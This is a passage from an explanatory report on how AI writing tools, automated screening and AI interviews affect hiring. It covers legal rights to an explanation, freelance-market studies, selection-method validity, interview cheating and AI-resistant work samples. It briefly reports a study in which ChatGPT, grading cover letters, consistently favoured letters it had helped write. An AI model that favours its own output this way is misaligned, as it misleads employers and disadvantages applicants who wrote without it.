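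Secrecy can, however, reduce mistakes for an employer that hasn't allowed for gaming, as long as applicants guess the bar too low. Suppose the bar is 50. If it is public, the unqualified applicants at 48 and 49 raise their scores to 50 and get in. If it is secret and everyone thinks it is 49, those applicants stop at 49 and fail, and the employer makes no mistakes. Many employers probably haven't allowed for gaming, so the research gives them less reason to publish their rules than the lending results suggest.

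A common reply to the dilemma is that disclosure does no harm when the criteria are hard to fake. This follows from Ghalme and colleagues' model. If every change that might get someone accepted costs more than acceptance is worth, nobody changes anything, whatever they believe about the rule, so the price of opacity is zero. For example, an employer that checks payroll certificates with the body that issues them can safely announce this, because the announcement tells honest applicants which documents to send without helping people who have no certificate.

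The reply is sound for qualifications that an employer verifies, but it doesn't cover much of what résumé screeners score. Applicants can use a chatbot to match a résumé more closely to the posting with almost no effort, so if employers published an exact matching formula, everyone would have reason to optimise for it. A sensible compromise is to publish the qualifications and how the employer checks them, but keep the exact weights private. Ghalme and colleagues compare a secret rule with a fully public one, so their results don't show how well this compromise would work.

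Explaining individual decisions also reveals the criteria. An applicant can learn little about the scoring rule from one rejection letter that gives a true reason, but a résumé service that collected 10,000 such letters could reconstruct a good part of it. An employer that fears gaming therefore has a reason to keep its explanations vague, which conflicts with laws that require useful ones.

### What the law requires

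Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements, according to *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, compliance firm Prighter's copy of part of the Act. Whoever used the system to make the decision must provide the explanation, so Dana would ask the employer, not its software vendor.

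The right applies only when the system is used for one of the high-risk purposes listed in an annex to the Act, which include employment. The decision must rest on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The person must also believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether one who merely thinks the screener misjudged her does.

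As of December 2026, it is also unclear whether jobseekers can use the right yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the general starting date is 2 August 2026, but the main high-risk rules on uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it appears from the text to apply already.

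However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk. An employer could argue that no hiring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 covers none of them before then. An applicant could answer that the annex already lists employment and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it. Both readings seem plausible.

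If the applicant is correct, employers have to explain their decisions for 16 months before the Act's main requirements apply to the systems involved. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The lack of authorities suggests that an applicant who got a poor explanation might also have trouble finding someone to enforce the right to an explanation.

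Some American rules require employers to disclose that they use AI but not to explain individual decisions. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. They must also tell candidates that they use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Dana would learn in advance that the software looked at payroll experience, but the law wouldn't entitle her to know why she scored 60. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 also requires employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring decisions.

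Lawsuits may reveal more than these notices do. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its system had rejected him for more than 100 jobs and that the system discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. A discrimination case can force a company to hand over evidence about how its software ranks people. But it doesn't give every rejected applicant a reason, and the evidence may reach only the lawyers and experts in the case.

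A January 2026 lawsuit against Eightfold, another hiring-software company, is more directly about access to information. Two jobseekers argued that the company's assessments of applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law that gives people the right to see and dispute reports employers use to judge them. If they succeed, an applicant like Dana could find out that the software had misread her six years of payroll work as six months and have the mistake corrected. She might still not learn how much those years counted towards her score.

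## What has happened in real labour markets

Much of the field evidence on applicants' AI tools comes from freelance websites, because they store every application, who got the job and often how the client rated the work. Lawsuits may eventually reveal how a few screeners treated particular applicants, but online job platforms already hold records on a much larger scale. Jobs on freelance websites are short, and a person usually chooses whom to hire.

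### The price of a tailored proposal

On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a task, and workers reply with a short written proposal and a bid (the price they want). In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. These jobs drew 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

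Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had clearly read the posting and understood the task. The five criteria about tailoring counted double, and a proposal scored zero on these if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. They then estimated how employers traded off this grade against price, allowing for the worker's reputation on the platform, their country and how quickly they applied.

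Before ChatGPT, a proposal graded one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. Given two similar workers, an employer would have been about equally likely to pick a well-tailored proposal at $126 or an ordinary one at $100. By spring 2024, the same difference in grade was worth $14.85, while a better reputation was worth more than before.

| One standard deviation more of | Worth before ChatGPT | Worth from late March to July 2024 |
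|---|---|---|
| Tailoring in the proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation on the platform | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The paper's abstract says that employers were willing to pay for customised applications before language models "but not after". This overstates the change, because the later premium is still more than half the earlier one and clearly different from zero. The value of a single point on the grading scale fell further, by almost two-thirds, because the grades were more spread out by then.

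Employers seem to have been right to trust tailoring less. Among workers hired before ChatGPT, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. In 2024, the estimated link was zero, and the margin of error was small enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

The link probably disappeared because proposals stopped showing how much effort a worker had made. Before ChatGPT, the median worker spent 42 seconds reading a posting and writing the proposal, and those who spent longer wrote better-tailored ones. Among workers with equally tailored proposals, those who spent twice as long were also about 3 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. That was still roughly true in 2024, so careful workers were still a better choice. But among proposals written with the platform's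 own AI tool, the ones that took longer were slightly less tailored, so employers could no longer identify careful workers from the text.

A comparison of two periods also reflects whatever else changed between them. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers getting around 60 applications within a few minutes. Judging by their clicks, employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterwards, so a larger share went unread. Some of the drop in the premium could come from hurried reading, or from changes in the kind of coding work people outsourced.

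### A simulated market without the signal

To isolate the effect of losing the written signal, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, which is a set of equations for how workers and employers make their choices. It builds on Spence's signalling model. In simplified form, a worker chooses a bid *b* and an amount of effort *t* to maximise

P(*b*, *t*) × (*b* − *c*) − *k*(*t*, *a*)

*P* is the chance of getting the job, *c* is the worker's cost of doing the job, and *k* is the cost of effort on the proposal. Workers with more ability, *a*, have a lower *k*. Employers see each worker's bid, proposal and profile, form a belief about the worker's ability, and hire whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

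The data contain no direct measure of *a* or *c*, so Galdin and Silbert inferred them from workers' behaviour and from how the chance of getting hired varied with bids and effort. If a worker spends three minutes on a proposal when similar workers stop after one, the model implies that effort is easier for her and therefore that she is more able. Employers' choices imply that they would pay about $52 for a one-standard-deviation increase in this estimated ability.

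In the estimated market, proposal grades had a correlation of 0.55 with workers' ability. Reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers had little else to judge it by. The researchers then removed proposals from the model, let workers choose new bids, and had employers decide from bids and profiles alone.

| Outcome | Simulated change without written signals |
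|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | 19% less often |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | 14% more often |
| Average wage | Down 5% |
| Share of jobs filled | Down 1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | Down 4% |
| Employers' surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | Down 1% |

More able workers in this market tended to have slightly higher costs, so they won fewer jobs when employers relied more on price. If the top fifth of workers had been winning 30 of every 100 jobs, they would now win about 24. Employers got weaker workers but paid them less, so their surplus (what either side gains from hiring beyond what it gives up) stayed about the same.

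Nobody has observed these changes in a real market. The researchers estimated the model only on pre-ChatGPT data, and they simulated a market in which proposals are worthless, whereas the real premium for tailoring only fell to $14.85. The simulated losses are also losses of ability as the model defines it. If some capable coders hate writing proposals, the model counts them as less able, and hiring more of them would do less harm than the table suggests.

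The 19% figure has attracted the most attention. The Tuck School of Business article calls the result an "alarmingly dystopian race-to-the-bottom", which is hard to reconcile with the simulation's 1% fall in total surplus. The main change is in who gets the work, which is serious for a good coder who loses a fifth of her jobs.

### Letters at the click of a button

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that generated a proposal from the job posting and their profile. Employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared how proposals changed among workers with and without access to the tool. This difference-in-differences method removes any change that affects both groups equally.

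The September 2025 version of the study covers 5 million letters sent over eight months for jobs in internet marketing and PHP programming. Using the tool made a letter's wording match the posting much more closely, by 1.36 standard deviations. People who had written the best-tailored letters before gained 27% less than the weakest writers, so the tool narrowed the gap between them. Most users submitted the AI's draft with little or no editing.

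A callback is when an employer contacts a worker for a private conversation. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, according to the study's November 2026 version. The drop was immediate and larger among experienced employers, who presumably noticed sooner that tailored letters had become easy to produce. Only 17% of letters came from the tool, but employers who couldn't tell which ones had a reason to trust every tailored letter less, including those that workers had written themselves.

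It's harder to say how much of the 52% this tool caused. OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, and the fall in the correlation comes from comparing the periods before and after the launch, without a separate control group. A weaker correlation with callbacks shows only that employers changed their behaviour. The evidence that they were right to change it comes from Galdin and Silbert's job ratings. Both studies use the same platform, so they support each other less than two studies of different markets would.

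The tool doesn't seem to have helped its users much. In the 2025 version of the paper, using it raised the chance of a callback by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7.0%, but the estimate was not statistically significant by the usual standard and the effect faded after two months. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer mentions a gain in callbacks. The data are too imprecise to establish that the tool gave a brief advantage that disappeared as employers caught on, though that would be plausible.

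Workers were more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing the AI's draft. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time was associated with a rise in the offer rate equal to about half the average rate for AI-written letters. The comparison is between applications by the same worker, so the result doesn't just reflect careful people doing better. However, workers may edit more when a job suits them, and that suitability could explain the offers.

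Cui and colleagues also found no change in the platform's overall rates of hiring, interviewing or job completion after the launch, though they call this result preliminary. It is compatible with the simulation, which predicted only a 1.5% fall in the share of jobs filled, but it doesn't support the idea that hiring on the platform broke down.

### Paying less attention to who does the work

In both studies of Freelancer.com, employers responded by relying more on workers' track records. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found what looks like the opposite on Upwork, a larger competitor. The study followed 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

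The researchers' measure of human capital covers a freelancer's skills, education, work history, self-description and past ratings. They trained a model to use this information and the freelancer's hourly rate to predict how many contracts the freelancer would win in a quarter. They then used Shapley values, a method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, to calculate how much each kind of information contributed. They also compared types of work that language models can do easily with types that the models can't.

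After ChatGPT's release, the contribution of human capital fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed types of work, relative to work with no exposure, while the contribution of price rose by about 1.1%. In exposed fields, freelancers with strong profiles lost some of their advantage, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. The effects grew over time and were largest near the end of the data.

Siddiq and Zhang think AI has made freelancers' output more alike, so clients have less reason to pay for a better freelancer. If they're right, the change has little to do with applications. A client can reasonably give less weight to a translator's degree when any competent translator with AI will deliver much the same text, whereas an employer who hires the worse of two applicants because they can't tell them apart has made a mistake.

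The study can't separate these situations well. Its data don't include freelancers' proposals, so it can't show whether clients had stopped trusting them. The profiles date from March 2026, so they don't exactly match what clients saw in 2021, and they leave out freelancers who had already closed their accounts.

The conflict with the Freelancer.com results may be smaller than it looks. The 7.8% figure combines reputation with education and self-description, so it isn't directly comparable with the premium for reputation alone. The Freelancer.com data also stop in mid-2024, before the period when the Upwork effects were largest. Still, language models code well, and employers hiring coders on Freelancer.com were about as sensitive to price in 2024 as before ChatGPT. If AI had already made coders interchangeable, price would probably have mattered more.

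### Better letters without more interviews

Freelance tasks are very different from the payroll job Dana wants. The field experiment closest to ordinary hiring is Dutch. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 university students who were looking for work and had them write cover letters for real entry-level job descriptions at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT after a ten-minute lesson in prompting. The others got a lesson on LinkedIn and had no access to chatbots. Two recruiters from the relevant firm graded each letter and CV without knowing about the two groups.

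ChatGPT improved the letters' overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, a modest and only weakly significant gain. Introductions and closings improved most, and weaker letters gained more than strong ones. But the recruiters' stated likelihood of inviting the applicant to an interview did not detectably change.

The researchers' explanation is that ChatGPT improved the parts that recruiters care least about. The section on motivation best predicted an interview, followed by layout and clarity. Students asked ChatGPT for help with their motivation as often as with anything else, but that section did not improve significantly. ChatGPT made the text clearer by cutting the rate of language errors by 39%, but it also used longer words that made the text harder to read.

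This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. The estimated gain for the motivation section was 0.15 standard deviations, which isn't reliably different from the 0.25 for the introduction. Recruiters gave about 28% of applicants without ChatGPT a high chance of an interview. For applicants with ChatGPT, the margin of error allows anything from roughly 14% to 48%. "No more interviews" therefore means that the researchers couldn't detect an effect, and they could have missed a useful advantage for applicants. The recruiters also only said how likely they were to invite someone, and the model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

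In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged a selection of the letters. Some were told which letters were written with ChatGPT's help, while others knew only that some were. The labels made no difference on average, but recruiters who saw them rated the best human-written letters more highly and were more likely to invite the writers. Without labels, recruiters were no better than chance at spotting ChatGPT's help. So strong writers who avoid AI may miss out on credit that recruiters would give them if they knew.

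*Labor market signals*, the version that the *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted in February 2026, concludes that language models make letters less informative. The researchers base this partly on the larger gains for weaker letters. In the working-paper version, they estimated the resulting loss of labour-market efficiency at up to 0.8%. Like the 1% loss for Freelancer.com, this figure comes from simulating a calibrated model.

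### Whether strong or weak applicants gain more

Neither Freelancer.com nor the Dutch recruiters had an independent measure of who was qualified. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, got one by running an online experiment instead of studying a real market. They paid 343 people to write pitches, half of them for jobs in data science or management consulting and half for start-up ideas. Each person wrote for one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to rewrite the pitch. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field.

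Access to ChatGPT made the pitches more polished and more alike, and it increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. Evaluators were willing to pay about $2 more for a background check or market research, so they seem to have noticed that the pitches had become less informative.

The 4% to 9% figure depends on how one measures errors. The usual measure, the squared difference between the truth and the estimated probability, rose only from an average of 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. The increase is clear when the researchers take logarithms, which give more weight to small errors, or when they measure how unsure evaluators were. The share of judgments that were confident and right fell from 22% to 19%, while the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%. ChatGPT seems to have increased evaluators' uncertainty more than it misled them.

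The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. Even without ChatGPT, their average squared error was higher than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every writer a 50% chance of being experienced. They recognised experienced writers slightly more often than chance, but many of their confident judgments were wrong. An employer whose staff judge cover letters this poorly loses little when the letters become less informative.

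In the researchers' model, the outcome depends on the covariance between a writer's expertise and the boost they get from AI, the relationship that *b* described in the earlier correlation example. Across all writers in the experiment, this covariance was slightly negative, so writers with less expertise gained a little more, although the evidence for this was weak.

The average combines opposite results from two groups of writers. Among those from English-speaking countries, people without experience gained more from ChatGPT, and evaluators made more errors. Among those from countries such as France, Mexico and Poland, experienced people gained more. On one of the two error measures, the effect was significantly more favourable for this group, with an estimated decrease in errors instead of an increase. The researchers suggest that a Polish data scientist knows the technical terms in English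 and can use them to direct the chatbot, while a Polish novice lacks both the terms and the fluency. This explanation seems reasonable, but the experiment did not test it directly.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Cowgill adds that good candidates' work is already close to the best possible in many applications. A strong consultant's cover letter may have no room to improve, so only weaker candidates can gain from AI. On a task with more room for improvement, experts might use AI to increase their lead.

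The set-up differs from real hiring in two ways that probably matter. Evaluators knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, while real employers usually have to guess. Everyone also wrote the version without ChatGPT first, so the ChatGPT version had the added benefit of being a second attempt, although comparisons between different writers gave similar results.

### Clear writing and costly writing

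One field experiment seems to contradict this. Horton, Emma Wiles and Zanele Munyikwa tested a writing assistant that raised hiring by 8%, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. If making good writing easier destroys information, these employers should have ended up with worse workers.

The results are easier to reconcile if we separate clarity from signalling, a distinction Abbas Nejad and colleagues make, following Wiles and her co-authors. A tool that fixes grammar makes an application clearer without hiding anything an employer needs, but one that produces evidence of effort without the effort removes a signal.

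The writing assistant mostly made résumés clearer. It corrected text that people had already written, and the résumés were only about 70 words long. Four-fifths of the jobseekers came from countries where English isn't the main language, and without help their error rate was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% for the Dutch students. Employers can also learn little from a résumé written once and sent everywhere about how carefully the applicant read a particular posting, so they had less of that information to lose.

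Applicants on Freelancer.com write each proposal for one job. Before ChatGPT, employers there paid a premium for tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert detected none for clear English, a professional tone or a mention of relevant skills and experience. This fits the idea that employers were looking for effort. It also means the studies do disagree about how much employers value clarity, and the difference between résumés and proposals may not fully explain why.

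The writing-assistant experiment ran in 2021, when an employer had no particular reason to doubt a well-written résumé. An employer reading the same résumé in 2026 would probably give its author less credit. The 8% gain is therefore good evidence about writing help, but it isn't a sound basis for predicting how much a chatbot will help applicants now.

### Who else has the tool, and who reads the result

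The writing-assistant and Dutch experiments compare people who had help with people who didn't, so they estimate the advantage of having help that others lack. That advantage could disappear when everyone has the tool.

Partial adoption also explains why findings on whether AI makes applications more alike seem to conflict. On Freelancer.com, the spread of tailoring grades grew by more than half after ChatGPT's release, because some workers used AI and got very high grades while others wrote proposals as before. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, every writer in the AI condition had access to AI, and the variance of the evaluators' ratings fell by about 9%. Grades on Freelancer.com may also become more alike as more workers there adopt AI.

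Losing a signal could do more damage in permanent hiring than in freelance work, because a bad permanent hire costs a company far more than picking the wrong coder for a $150 task costs a client. A graduate applying for a first job also has no reputation score for an employer to fall back on. But companies have more chances to catch a mistake, through interviews and tests, before anyone starts work. The simulated 19% therefore can't be applied to permanent jobs such as payroll clerk, where the true figure could be higher or lower.

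Most of this evidence also concerns human readers. Freelancer.com's software ranks applications mainly by reputation and past performance, and ignores the bid and the proposal's text. A tailored letter therefore doesn't improve a worker's ranking and can only help persuade a human reader, and these readers began to discount tailoring within months of ChatGPT's release. Software that scores text won't discount tailoring until someone retrains it.

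In the Dutch study, the researchers also had ChatGPT grade the same letters, without telling it which ones it had helped to write. It consistently gave those letters higher scores, while the firms' recruiters showed no detectable preference for inviting the applicants it had helped. This result and the experiments on self-preference both suggest that an applicant could gain much more from a chatbot when another chatbot is reading. Applicants wrote the letters to get the attention of real employers, but ChatGPT's scores had no effect on anyone's chances.

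### The missing link to job performance

None of these studies observes an automated screener together with applicants who adapt to it and the later performance of the people it selects. Freelancer.com's five-star ratings come closest to a measure of performance, but they cover only workers whom a human employer chose, on tasks that take hours or days. The Dutch study measures only recruiters' intentions. Siddiq and Zhang count contracts, and nobody in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment did any work. The writing-assistant experiment measured employers' satisfaction, but before chatbots were in common use.

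The field evidence supports the claim that AI has made tailored text a weaker guide for human employers in at least one large freelance market. It doesn't show whether automated résumé screening now selects worse employees, or how much worse.

An employer could test whether its scores predict performance less well after applicants adapt, but the study would be expensive. The employer would have to keep every applicant's score, hire some people regardless of score, and follow their work for about a year, both before and after applicants adapted. If gaming halved the correlation between score and performance from 0.30 to 0.15, the employer would need to hire about 630 people in each period without looking at their scores to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a drop.

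## Where employers look when applications stop helping

An employer that doubts its résumé scores can collect other evidence. It can interview Dana, watch her run a practice payroll, or check her certificates with the bodies that issued them. This is the main reply to the pessimistic view of the arms race. Its strength depends on how well the other evidence predicts performance, how hard it is to fake, and whether an employer can afford to collect it from thousands of applicants.

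### How much there was to lose

Psychologists compare selection methods by predictive validity, the correlation between a method's scores and job performance. For years the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised them, mostly downward. The last column shows the gap between the average scores of Black and White Americans, in standard deviations.

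| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Black–White gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Scored questionnaire about the applicant's past | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

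In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers in a set way. How well these interviews predict job performance varies a lot. The middle 80% of true correlations runs from 0.18 to 0.66, so a badly designed interview may be no better than an informal conversation.

The two sets of estimates differ mainly in how much researchers raised them to correct for having results only for people already hired. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues explain that about 80% of the studies tested current employees, whose employers had usually chosen them in some other way. Earlier summaries gave these studies a large correction that suited only studies of applicants. Critics reply that selection can narrow the range of scores among employees too. Sackett and colleagues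 agree but think the necessary conditions are rare. If the critics are right, the true values are probably somewhere between the two columns.

Years of experience, which recruiters often read off a résumé, is a weak predictor of job performance by either estimate. In *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) put the correlation between earlier experience and job performance at 0.06, using 44 samples with 11,785 people. This suggests that six years of payroll work is barely better evidence than three. But everyone in those samples had been hired, so it doesn't mean that someone with no payroll experience would do as well as Dana.

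Suppose an employer uses résumé scores to cut 10,000 applicants to 100, gives those 100 a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, and hires the best ten. If the résumé score has a validity of 0.07, the people hired perform about 0.92 standard deviations above the average applicant. If gaming makes the score worthless, they still perform about 0.74 standard deviations above the average applicant, because most of the gain comes from the interview.

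The loss is much larger if the résumé score was good. Risavy, Robie and colleagues (2022), in *Resumes vs. application forms*, point out that application forms can include questions like those in scored questionnaires, which weight each answer by how well it predicted performance in the past. A résumé screener trained on job performance might have come close to the questionnaires' validity of 0.38. The benefit from the people hired would then fall by more than half, from about 1.66 to 0.74.

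These figures mostly come from existing employees, who had little reason to lie, and from before applicants had chatbots. They are therefore a guide to how well a method can work when people don't fake their responses.

### Automated interviews

No recruiter has to conduct an automated interview, so an employer can offer one to nearly every applicant. The best evidence comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), which reports the experiment with 70,884 applications mentioned earlier. A recruitment company was hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. It randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose. The AI and the human recruiters followed the same interview guide. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human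 recruiter made every hiring decision.

Applicants interviewed by AI received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a human. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The extra hires did not seem to be worse, as they should have been if recruiters had simply become more lenient. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be in the job after a month, and the later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), found no decline in the productivity of those hired.

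The researchers think the AI interviews produced more relevant information because they were more consistent, which is plausible given how much better structured interviews do than unstructured ones. But some of the benefit could come from separating interviewing from judging, which a company could also do with two people. Human interviewers judged their own interviews, while the recruiters who judged the AI interviews hadn't taken part in them. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

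Brian Jabarian, one of the researchers, became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study ended. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he said that, for now, voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

The experiment is good evidence that software can ask the questions, but letting it judge the answers is riskier. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, describes a study by Akshat Lakhiwal and colleagues in which several hundred jobseekers recorded video answers. They exaggerated considerably more when they knew an AI would evaluate them. The AI scored exaggerators as highly as people who described the same qualifications honestly, whereas human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down.

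The remedy in that study was to explain the process. One group learned that the AI analyzed facial expressions, sentiment and keywords, and that it rated qualities such as teamwork. These people behaved as authentically as those who expected a human. This is some evidence against secrecy, but it is limited because the researchers described the criteria only broadly.

It is unclear whether applicants will put up with these interviews. In the field experiment, 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person. Only 5% of applicants assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. But Fortune (2026) reports that about four in ten candidates surveyed by Greenhouse, the hiring-software vendor, had quit a hiring round that required an AI interview. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced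 an AI Interview*, a survey of 2,950 jobseekers, 46% wanted the option of a human interviewer. The experiment deserves more weight, at least for call-centre jobs in the Philippines, because it measured behaviour, while the surveys relied on what people said.

### Hidden help and false identities

Applicants have already adapted to remote interviews. Built In describes assistants that transcribe the interviewer's question and write an answer for the candidate to read aloud, sometimes from a transparent panel over the video call. An applicant who subscribes to one and can deliver its answers convincingly no longer needs to know anything about payroll to fake a good answer about it.

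In a 2026 survey by the Institute of Student Employers, a British association, 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by applicants, up from 85% a year earlier and 78% the year before that. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) adds that 66% reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview and 47% reported candidates using it in online assessments. Like the figure for employers who thought they had rejected real people, these are shares of employers, not candidates.

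Estimates of how many candidates cheat are weaker. Fabric, which sells AI interviews and cheating detection, flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. It flagged anyone whose estimated probability of cheating was above 40%, so some of those flagged were more likely honest than not. If its probabilities are accurate, the flagged candidates who did cheat make up at least 15% of all candidates, and possibly far more. Fabric also says that 61% of the flagged candidates scored above the pass mark, but some of these may have been honest, because fluent candidates pass interviews too and may be more likely to be flagged wrongly. In a survey by Blind, an anonymous network for professionals, 20% of US workers said they had secretly used AI in an interview in 2025.

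Recruiters' own methods of detecting AI look poor. The head of one Manchester agency told Tech Times UK that he listens for delays, filler phrases and very formal language, and usually ends the interview if he detects AI. But people who are nervous or speaking a second language also pause and sound formal.

Some employers also worry that the person on the screen isn't the applicant. Dynamic Business' *Boomerang hires, fake candidates and AI interviewers* raises this concern, and The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn't need to be the CIA* (2026) calls the resulting identity checks a depressing consequence of the arms race. Both are commentary, and anecdotes about fake candidates are much easier to find than counts. An honest applicant like Dana can pass an identity check just by showing a passport, but the check doesn't test whether she can run a payroll.

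### Back to the same room

In-person interviews make most of this cheating harder. An applicant sitting across a table can't read answers from a hidden panel, and if a stand-in attends the interview, the employer may notice when a different person arrives on the first day. Deloitte announced in 2024 that it was bringing back face-to-face interviews in the UK to stop graduates and apprentices from using AI to cheat, according to Fortune (2024).

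Greenhouse's surveys suggest that many others have followed. In a survey of 665 American recruiters and hiring managers, covered by HR Dive, 39% said they were holding more in-person interviews to check that candidates were genuine. In Greenhouse's 2026 survey of five countries, more than half of employers had added an extra human interview, Employment Practices Solutions reports. Both figures come from a vendor, though they run against its interest in selling automated interviews.

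An extra interview is most useful if it's structured. If it's an informal conversation judged on instinct, its validity is probably closer to 0.19 than 0.42, and it slows hiring for little benefit.

The larger problem is the time interviews take. Interviewing 100 people for 45 minutes each takes 75 hours. Interviewing 10,000 would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's working time. Employers therefore still need a way to choose the 100, and if they use a gamed résumé score, Dana may never get an interview in which to prove herself. Some employers respond to the volume with more automation, as the title of Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) indicates.

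### Work samples

In a work sample, applicants do a piece of the job. Work samples scale better than interviews if applicants complete them at home and software marks them, but then a chatbot can do the work for them.

The AI company Anthropic has had this happen repeatedly with its own models. Hume, who runs the test, describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* a take-home exercise in which engineers speed up code for a simulated chip. Candidates could use AI, as they would at work. About 1,000 people took the original version over a year and a half, and it helped the company hire most of its performance engineering team. Several of the best hires came straight from university with little experience on paper, so a résumé screener might well have missed them.

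By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole exercise to a model. A newer model then beat almost all the humans. Hume moved the starting point to where that model got stuck and cut the time limit from four hours to two. The revised exercise worked for several months, until the next model matched the best human score within the two hours.

Hume decided against banning AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. He also rejected requiring candidates to beat the model by a wide margin, since they would spend half their time understanding the problem while the model was already solving it. He tried a new exercise based on a real problem from his work, but the model solved that too. He settled on odd puzzles with a tiny instruction set, unlike anything in ordinary programming. Early scores tracked the quality of candidates' past work, but Hume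 regrets that the test no longer resembles the job. Models have improved since then, so the puzzles may no longer work either.

Anthropic has more expertise in this than any payroll department, and it still had to keep replacing its test. Most employers can probably no longer use unsupervised work samples to rank people on tasks that AI does well. Supervision makes faking harder again. Dana can come in for two hours and prepare a month's payroll from messy records while someone watches. If she'd have AI at work, she can use it in the test, and the supervisor can see how she handles its mistakes. The employer pays for the room and the supervisor, and it should probably pay Dana as well. A longer paid trial reveals more, but someone who already has a job can't easily take a week off to do one.

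Work samples and job knowledge tests also make little sense when people learn the job after being hired, as Sackett and colleagues note.

### The order of the tests

An employer that uses several tests has to decide whether to tell applicants the order. Qiu and Shan (2026) study this decision mathematically in *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*. In their model, applicants have to pass two tests and can change how they present themselves before each one, for example by stressing technical detail for the first and teamwork for the second.

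Keeping the order of tests secret may make it harder for unqualified applicants to get through, because they have to prepare for both tests at once, but it burdens qualified applicants too. Qiu and Shan prove that, of all the arrangements that let in nobody unqualified, a known, fixed order with tests stricter than the real requirements accepts the most qualified people. They also show that an employer could do better still by talking to applicants first and then assigning each to one of two test sequences. Each sequence keeps out everyone unqualified, and together they admit everyone qualified.

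The proof assumes that faking gets steadily harder the further people move from the truth, and that it is equally hard for everyone. Those assumptions are reasonable for a supervised exercise. But making résumé screens and take-home tests stricter runs into the same problem as raising the bar, because they would have to demand more than any chatbot can produce.

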